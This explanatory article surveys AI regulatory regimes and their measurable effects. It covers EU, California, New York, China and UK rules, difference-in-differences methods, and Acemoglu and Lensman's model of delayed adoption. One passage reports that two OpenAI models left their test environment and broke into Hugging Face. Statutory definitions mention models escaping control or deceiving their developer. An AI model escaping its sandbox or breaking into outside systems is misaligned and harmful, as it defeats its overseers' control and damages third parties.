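# How regulation shapes the course of AI development, and how its effects can be tested

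## What a regulatory regime can change in AI development

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation uses law to influence how companies build, release and operate AI systems. It became a major political issue after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Hadfield notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that legislators in the American states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by the middle of 2025. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A regulatory regime is the set of rules, enforcers and penalties that such a company faces in one jurisdiction. Regimes differ mainly in when the government steps in and who bears the consequences of a mistake.

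### One release decision under five regimes

Suppose a company has just trained a new model. Its tests give some indication that the model could help an unskilled person carry out a serious cyberattack, but the tests are crude and the staff disagree about them. A competitor is two months behind. The company can release the model now or hold it back for more work.

Under ex ante approval, the company cannot decide alone whether to train or release a model. An ex ante rule is any duty that a developer must meet before it trains, releases or uses a system. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval process based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A developer would need permission for any training run above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation at which legal duties begin. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements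 for release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the experiments would be run, the regulator would check the results, and a document would state how the developer may deploy the model. The regulator would include the suspected hacking ability in its requirements, and the model would stay unreleased until an experiment settled whether it had that ability.

Supporters like this regime because it puts the burden of proof on the party with the most knowledge. Regulators would also have few models to examine, since few companies can afford to train them. Aviation is the main precedent. *Certified Safe* counted two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But aircraft engineers have a good idea which tests predict a crash, while the proposal lists the lack of reliable experiments for AI among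 its main obstacles. Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that requiring a licence only for release may also be too late, since thieves can take a model, or its developer can use it internally, before then.

Disclosure duties leave the choice with the company but require it to report what it knows. In the registry that Hadfield proposes with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, the developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much computation and what data it used to build the model, which tests it ran, and what it knows about the risks. The company in the example could report its suspicion and release the model the same day. But commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could quickly halt commercial use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

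The best argument for disclosure starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International Scientific Report on AI, an assessment by 96 experts. Early measures may turn out useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared (quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's 2025 disclosure law by arguing that it produces evidence for later rules and meanwhile leaves safety practice to the companies with the expertise. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive.

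Ex post liability means payment or punishment after a system has caused harm. A company can release a model without prior approval, but it has to weigh the damages it might owe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that developers now keep the profits of a risky release while strangers bear much of the risk, and that developers would take the precautions worth taking if they had to pay for the harm. Negligence law does too little because it holds developers liable only if they failed to follow established precautions, and nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough. Weil therefore wants strict liability, under which the developer pays however careful it was.

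No company could pay for a true catastrophe, so Weil proposes making companies pay punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion), so each victim would collect a further $20 million in punitive damages. American courts would have to change their doctrine first, since they normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. The scheme also works only if near misses are common. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms 1,000 times as large as a company could insure. With only ten, Weil expects the incentive to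 fail for the most extreme risks.

Under self-regulation, the company consults a safety policy that it wrote and can rewrite. The main argument for this approach is that government regulation would work poorly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a single government regulator could keep up, because agencies adopt new technology slowly and Congress has underfunded even the office that enforces its popular export controls on AI chips. Ball also expects industries that AI threatens, such as law and health care, to lobby a central regulator for rules that make AI less useful. Ball proposes government-authorized private certifiers rather than pure self-regulation. Developers could choose to accept the certifiers' oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Hadfield objects to leaving regulation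 to industry because private firms then choose the level of risk that everyone else must live with, and there is no settled science for measuring that risk.

Under direction by the state, officials decide whether the company may supply the model and to whom. The United States has moved some way toward this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes reports that leading developers have accepted the government's right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. The argument for state direction is national security. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's file gets the model without paying to train it, and even Weil grants that companies may be unable to prevent such theft on their own. But state direction also puts foreign customers at risk of losing access. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable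 overnight.

Actual regimes mix these forms. In July 2026 the White House was preparing a "voluntary" review of new models, but one of the open questions was whether it was voluntary at all (Hess, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026). A draft bill from the developer Anthropic would let the government stop a release, but only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). That power is much weaker than approval, which keeps a model off the market until the developer has justified releasing it.

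Regulatory markets, an idea Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, combine government and private regulation. The government sets an outcome, for instance that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do. It then licenses several private regulators, and each works out its own tests and requirements for achieving that outcome. Every developer must buy the services of one of these regulators, which have to keep showing the government that their methods work. Hadfield hopes this will draw on technical skill that agencies lack while elected governments still choose the acceptable risk. Developers would presumably prefer a lenient regulator, so the system depends heavily on the government's ability to catch lenient ones, a problem game theorists have modeled formally.

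### What rules can change, and through which channels

The trajectory of AI development has six parts that researchers can measure at least roughly. Speed can be measured by release dates, test scores and the computation used in training. Direction is the share of money and staff going to each line of research. Location is where companies hire, train models and first sell them, and concentration is the share of revenue or computing power held by the few largest companies. Openness is how many leading models outsiders can download and how much developers publish. Safety effort is the staff, computing time and testing that developers devote to preventing harm. A rule can be good for one of these and bad for another. Requiring approval before release might slow the company in the example, double its safety testing and push two smaller competitors out of the market.

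Regulation affects AI development most directly through the cost of compliance, which includes lawyers, audits and paperwork. Much of this cost is fixed, so it burdens small firms most. A hypothetical yearly bill of $5 million would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 25 percent for one with sales of $20 million. Rules aimed at the largest companies can come to cover small firms too because, as Ball points out, a threshold fixed at today's frontier will soon cover a far broader range of models.

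Waiting for approval costs a developer money even when the paperwork is cheap. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration, another common model for AI approval, have six to ten months to decide on a drug after its trials end. Ball expects any costly AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so a wait of six to ten months could use up most of a developer's head start. *Certified Safe* proposes doing much of the regulatory work during training, which would shorten the wait.

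A company that does not know what the law requires may hold back a product or avoid a country, while a clear rule lets it plan, even if the rule is strict. Weil argues that legislators should settle liability rules before the first large lawsuit, because the expectation of having to pay is what changes a developer's conduct.

Regulation may also affect AI development by increasing users' trust. Customers cannot inspect a model themselves, but more of them may buy if they believe a competent outsider has done so, and the extra revenue pays for further development. Conversely, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that safety failures could undermine the credibility of American AI abroad. It also cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent called themselves worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent optimistic or excited. Regulation might reassure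 some of the worried respondents, but the survey does not show that it would.

A developer may also relocate. Weil concedes that strict liability could push developers into countries with lighter rules, though they would still owe damages to people they harmed in the strict country, if its courts could reach their assets. How much a developer gains by moving depends on what the rule regulates. A company can avoid a rule on training models in a country by leaving, but a rule on selling there, like the registry that Hadfield proposes, applies wherever the company is based, unless it gives up that market.

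Rules also change which research is profitable. Under strict liability, a developer saves money by finding a new safety technique, but Weil argues that a rule prescribing known techniques gives it little reason to look for better ones. Because safety research also benefits competitors, Weil expects companies to do too little of it even under strict liability. Developers can also work around a rule. Many compute thresholds predate "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from additional training after the main run, and Ball observes that these thresholds would have missed models plainly at the frontier. A company that wanted to stay under such a threshold had a reason to invest in that kind of training.

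Rivals' responses can strengthen or cancel any of these effects. If the company in the example waits and its competitor does not, customers may switch to the competitor, and a similar model still comes out two months later. If the same rule binds both companies, neither falls behind the other by waiting. National rules give that protection only against domestic competitors.

### Five claims that evidence could test

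Arguments about AI policy return again and again to five claims about these channels.

1. Rules slow development or drive it away. If this is right, releases, investment or hiring should fall in the regulated place relative to similar places without the rule.
2. Rules redirect development. Total activity might hold steady while research moves toward whatever the rules favour, or toward whatever they fail to cover.
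3. Rules raise adoption by building trust. The evidence has to be that people and firms use AI more after a credible rule arrives; polls in which they ask for one are much weaker support.
4. One country's restraint hands the lead to its rivals. For this to happen the restrained country must actually slow down, and its rivals must not slow down with it.
5. Strict rules spread abroad. The usual name for this is the Brussels effect, after the seat of the European Union's main institutions: firms prefer to make one product for all markets, so they follow EU rules elsewhere too. Governments may also copy one another's laws, as New York and Illinois did with frameworks similar to California's, according to Singer and colleagues.

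The first and fifth claims are in tension, because a developer that leaves a strict market has no reason to follow that market's rules elsewhere.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

To know what a rule did, researchers would have to compare the world with the rule to the same world without it, but they can never observe this second world, the counterfactual. If a developer launches a product in Europe four months after launching it in America, the cause may be European law, a shortage of chips, or the time it takes to translate the product into two dozen languages. Researchers have to use what they can observe to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

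Difference-in-differences is one method for estimating a rule's effect. It compares the change in a group that the rule affects with the change in a similar group that it does not. Suppose country A passes a licensing law and its neighbour B does not. In the year before the law, founders start 40 AI companies in A and 30 in B; in the year after, they start 46 in A and 42 in B. The number rose by six in A and by twelve in B. Subtracting B's change from A's gives 6 − 12 = −6, so the estimate is that the law reduced the number of new companies in A by six a year, even though the number rose.

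That estimate assumes that, without the law, A would have gained as many companies as B did. This assumption can easily fail for AI because companies move. Suppose three of the founders in B moved there from A to escape the law. Without it, A would have had 49 new companies and B 39, a rise of nine in each. The law would then have reduced the number of new companies in A by three, half the estimate, without changing the worldwide total.

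An interrupted time series tracks only the affected group and tests whether its trend shifts at the date of the rule. It needs many observations before and after that date, and anything else that happened at the same time can be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

Both methods work best over months or a few years. Over longer periods, more factors affect the outcome, and countries in the comparison group may adopt the rule. A rule's effect on rare disasters is even harder to measure. If a rule halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from about 82 percent to about 90 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the rule had worked.

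Waiting for better data also has a drawback, known as the Collingridge dilemma after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, in words that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "control has become costly and slow". The reason is partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that, by then, groups with an interest in the technology have grown up around it and obstruct control. AI rules written now therefore rest partly on guesses, but if regulators wait for a decade of careful measurement, their rules may come too late to change much.

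Collingridge advised societies to respond to the dilemma by keeping several technical options open, so that no single choice becomes too difficult to reverse. Experience since then has been mixed. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, governments have done well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting known pollutants, and with systems like civil aviation, where engineers can build precautions into equipment and procedures. They have struggled with diffuse and poorly defined capabilities, which is a fair description of general-purpose AI.

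*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to act before the evidence is complete. Governments can keep their rules flexible and revise them as they learn. Researchers can also study possible futures early, asking what might happen if a technology is regulated or left alone. They can use formal models, written scenarios and wargames, in which people play the decision-makers, to examine even regimes that no country has yet tried.

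## How the main AI regimes work at the end of 2026

The company in the earlier example suspected that its new model could help an unskilled person carry out a cyberattack. Its legal duties in response to that suspicion depend on where it trains and sells the model. Suppose the company has yearly revenue of $10 billion and trained the model in California with 3 × 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). It releases the model widely, and a few months later an amateur criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers for a day. Nobody is physically harmed, but the hospital loses $40 million.

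### The European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It sorts uses of AI into tiers by risk. The top tier consists of banned practices, such as some forms of social scoring. The second tier covers high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, judging credit and law enforcement. Their makers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and, before selling a system, check that it meets the Act's requirements. The third tier carries only transparency duties, such as making sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other software falls outside all three. The same model can fall into any tier, depending on the product that someone builds with it.

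ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, and they added separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models. Each must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the company's model used 30 times that many. The company could try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

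The company needs no permission to train the model. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which it may know before training starts if the run is planned. Before release it must test the model and reduce the risks it finds, explicitly including cybersecurity risks. It can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Under the code, it sends a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, and can then release the model without waiting for an answer.

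The company would have to consider whether the attack on the hospital was a "serious incident", which it must report without undue delay. The code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 for some other harms. Under the Act's definition, such a disruption must be irreversible as well as serious, so the company's lawyers could argue that a one-day outage does not count. The $40 million loss might still qualify as serious harm to property.

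These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market (Gao, 2026, *EU AI Regulation Enters "Substantive Enforcement"*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For the company, the maximum would be $300 million. Fines for banned practices can reach 7 percent of turnover. The Commission may struggle to use these powers often, because its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

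The high-risk duties were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Commission proposed the package containing this law in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

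*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, says it is misleading to describe the Omnibus simply as a delay, as many people do. The Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. It extended the list of banned practices from eight to ten by adding systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans began on 2 December 2026. It also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). National authorities, which will police most high-risk systems, are less prepared. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao, only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

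### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes part of the gap that Ball noticed in older compute thresholds. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

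The company does not need the state's permission to train or release a model. It must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, when it brings in outside testers and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also protects safety staff who report dangers. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a substantial danger of catastrophe can go to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

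The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". Helping a human hacker does not count, so the company's suspicion about its model may fall outside the law unless the model could carry out most of the attack by itself.

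The same definition limits which incidents developers have to report. A critical safety incident must involve death, injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The attack on the hospital meets none of these conditions, so the company would not have to report it to California.

A case tested this part of the law in its first year. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024. The EU did not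 learn of the case through its reporting system either. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complaining that the EU found out from a company blog post.

This is a serious weakness in a law meant to produce evidence. Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 on that ground, but they concede that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

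New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that its duties were too broad and unspecific. The legislature then rewrote it to match California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The rewrite also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for each later one. The earlier limits are in the repealed text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026).

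Much of the final text of New York's law (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's word for word, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The attack on the hospital would go unreported in New York too. The laws differ mostly in how closely the state can supervise developers. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and to describe their safety practices "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

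The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement mainly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state has no stated power to refuse a developer because its model is dangerous. A company that never filed would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's running costs.

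Fines this small can hardly change the company's decision by themselves. One violation in California could cost it at most $1 million, or 0.01 percent of its revenue, a three-hundredth of the EU maximum. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report at release and report critical incidents, but they face even less pressure because both states' penalty clauses name only large developers. The laws probably work more through publicity, whistleblowers and the risk that a false statement will turn up in a later lawsuit than through fines.

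New York is still building its enforcement. Its new AI oversight office had made its first full-time hire by September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In November, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and the oversight office opened registration for developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states that now regulate frontier models.

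### Federal law and the attempt to override the states

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. Federal agencies can use older laws, such as those against deceiving customers, but no federal statute requires the developer to test its model, register it or report the attack on the hospital. The executive branch still has influence through the White House's "voluntary" review of new models and its reported say over who may buy the most advanced ones.

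The more immediate question is whether Washington will stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state laws that the administration considers burdensome, and Hochul signed the first RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. It could not cancel a state law by itself, because only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or an agency rule authorized by such an act can override state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed every federal attempt since then to block state AI laws, arguing that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase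 State AI Laws*, 2026).

Congress could override state AI laws by passing a law of its own. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). For the example company, the audits could matter more than anything in SB 53, which requires a developer to describe how it uses outside testers but does not require outside testing. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and House Democrats rejected it within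 hours.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) confirmed in December that nobody had formally introduced the draft. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the RAISE Act is on course to take effect on time. If Congress did act, SB 53 would give way, because under its own terms it has no effect where federal law overrides it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think the new Congress could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. A bill that only blocks state laws now looks unlikely. A compromise that replaces state laws with strict federal duties is more plausible, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override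 his veto.

The states are preparing to go further. New York's proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). California lawmakers opened their new session in December with bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI systems that improve themselves. Newsweek notes that the Obernolte–Trahan draft could conflict with some of these bills.

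### China

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies put into force in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Research and internal use are exempt, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering. The company must still get its training data from lawful sources and have consent or another legal basis to use personal information.

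A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a registration with the Cyberspace Administration before its public launch. The registration is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because officials test the service and can hold back its launch. By the end of March 2025 the agency had registered 346 generative AI services.

Under guidance from 2024, a developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything. Many of the risks are political,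 because the Interim Measures require content to uphold "core socialist values". The company's suspicion about hacking would get less attention than it would in Brussels, although the rules do cover malicious code.

Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for a crime, as in the attack on the hospital, it must restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report to the authorities. Regulators can suspend a service or have a foreign one blocked. Fines come from other laws. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and serious misuse of personal data can lead to fines of up to 5 percent of yearly turnover.

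### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI law. A 2023 white paper set out five principles, such as fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, but developers give it access voluntarily. The company could therefore ask the institute to investigate its suspicion about hacking, then release the model immediately, whatever the institute found.

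The British government would not require the company to report the attack on the hospital as an AI incident. If the attackers had exposed patients' records, the hospital would have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator. The largest fines also come from general laws. They reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover for data protection breaches and 10 percent under the Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots. In 2024 the government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

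The table compares what a large frontier developer owes under each regime.

| Regime | Before training | Before release | After an incident | Enforcer and largest fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, document | Report serious incidents without undue delay | AI Office; 3% of turnover or €15 million for model duties | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
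| California | No permission; publish and follow a safety framework | Publish a summary of risk assessments | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Attorney General and a state office; $1 million, then $3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
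| US federal law | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty | No fine specific to frontier models | Draft law not introduced |
| China | Lawful training data | Security assessment and registration for public services | Stop the misuse, keep records, report | Cyberspace Administration and others; 10 million yuan, or 5% of turnover for personal data | Since August 2023 |
| UK | No AI-specific duty | Voluntary testing | No AI-specific duty | Existing regulators; 4% or 10% of turnover under general laws | Older laws only |

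### Why it is hard to tell which rule did what

Each of these governments uses more than one family of regulation. The EU combines disclosure for models with checks before sale for high-risk systems, and relies on a voluntary code to fill in the details. From 9 December 2026, a revised directive also makes producers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective software. California started from self-regulation. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law then made it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework. If frameworks become more detailed after 2026, the law may be the reason, or the developers may just have continued what they were doing. Fear of the new penalty would be a plausible cause if the frameworks became vaguer instead.

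Overlapping laws can also make the effect of a single law hard to measure. When the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, nearly every large developer it covers will already have spent a year under California's almost identical law. Comparing developers before and after that date could therefore show no change even if disclosure laws had a large effect. There is no good American control group either, because the act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in New York.

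In Europe, the effect of any one rule is hard to isolate because several things happened at once. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, and new transparency duties began for chatbots and deepfakes. Both came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. If a developer launched a product late in Europe that autumn, any of these could have been the reason. The same difficulty arises in China, where developers have faced American controls on chip exports as well as registration.

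The changes to the dates also make the rules' effects harder to measure, because companies act on the law they expect. A maker of hiring software had two years to prepare for August 2026, and may have paid for lawyers and audits before the Omnibus gave it 16 more months. A study that dates the high-risk rules from December 2027 would miss that spending, while using August 2026 would mean trying to measure the effect of duties that did not yet apply.

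Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying a single duty instead of a whole law. Under the AI Act, for example, developers have until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models into compliance if those models were on the European market before 2 August 2025, while newer models have to comply from the day of release. Comparing how one developer documents its older and newer models would hold the company and the country constant. But the newer models are also more capable, and the developer might document them more thoroughly for that reason alone.

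## Economic models of when rules should slow adoption

Economists can use a mathematical model to compare an economy with and without a rule while changing nothing else, which researchers studying a real law can rarely do. The results, however, depend on the model's assumptions. Since 2023, several economists have used such models to ask whether governments should slow the spread of AI. They disagree, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

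### Learning by waiting

Later authors usually start from the model in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). Its economy has many sectors, which we can think of as schools, banks and hospitals. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, an event the paper calls a disaster. When a disaster strikes, the sectors that have switched try to switch back, but some cannot. In one of the paper's examples, once schools rely on language models, it may be impossible to remove them, even if they turn out to harm learning.

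At the start nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever come, so a sector that waits can decide later with better information. A planner who cares about the whole of society should switch a sector to the new technology when

αQN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. QO and QN are the quality of the old and the new technology, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the loss to expect from switching this year, and it multiplies a probability by a cost:

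- μλη is the yearly chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology. μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.
- The bracket is the cost of getting stuck. The sector loses the old technology's output, which would have grown at the rate gO. It keeps the new technology, which produces α but does harm δ for each unit of quality, and whose quality grows at the rate gN. ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Dividing a yearly amount by ρ minus its growth rate gives its total value today.

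Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1, δ = 2, QO = 1, QN = 1.2, ρ = 0.05, gO = 0.01, gN = 0.03, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. Switching gains the sector 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 this year. The loss from getting stuck is 1/0.04 + 1.2/0.02 = 25 + 60 = 85. If the probability of harm is 10 percent, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 85 = 0.425, which is more than 0.2, so the sector should wait. At 4 percent, the expected loss is only 0.17, so it should switch.

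If the new technology improves by 4 percent a year instead of 3, the loss from getting stuck rises to 25 + 120 = 145. At a 4 percent probability of harm, the expected loss becomes 0.29, and the sector should again wait.

The paper's most surprising result is that the faster a dangerous technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it. Faster improvement also makes the harm grow faster, and a sector that is stuck with the technology bears all of that harm. A sector loses little by waiting in comparison, because the technology keeps improving in the meantime and the sector gets the better version when it switches.

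Faster improvement also widens the quality gap between the two technologies, which is a reason to switch sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that this effect can be the stronger one only in the early years. In the example, a sector that starts from a 10 percent probability of harm should wait a little over four years if the technology improves by 3 percent a year, and more than six and a half years if it improves by 4 percent.

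The result needs strong assumptions. Harm must be large and grow in proportion to the technology's power, two conditions stated in the abstract of the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024). If some sectors would still want the technology after a disaster, faster improvement could favour faster adoption. The technology must also improve at the same pace whether or not anybody uses it, which is doubtful for AI because developers fund new models partly with revenue from old ones. Finally, people must learn about the harm simply through the passage of time.

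Acemoglu and Lensman also ran their model with numbers meant to represent AI. They set the probability of disaster at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and assumed that half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. These figures are only an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the inputs.

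### Taxes and temporary bans

Companies will switch too early if they bear only part of the harm. Suppose a company in the example would bear harm of 1 per unit of quality, half of society's 2. At a 10 percent probability of harm, its expected loss is 0.125, less than the gain of 0.2, so it switches even though society would be better off if it waited. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a yearly tax on using the technology corrects this if it equals the expected harm that the company ignores. Here the right tax is 0.30, which brings the company's total cost to 0.425, the same as society's. The tax rises as the technology improves and falls as people grow more confident. It eventually fades to zero only if λ is greater than gN, meaning that people learn about the danger faster than the technology improves.

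A government would need to set a separate tax for each sector, which requires knowing how much harm each sector could do. A single tax works only if the sectors that could harm society most are also the ones whose companies have the most to lose. Social media may not meet this condition. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms. Under a single tax, the platforms would adopt AI too early.

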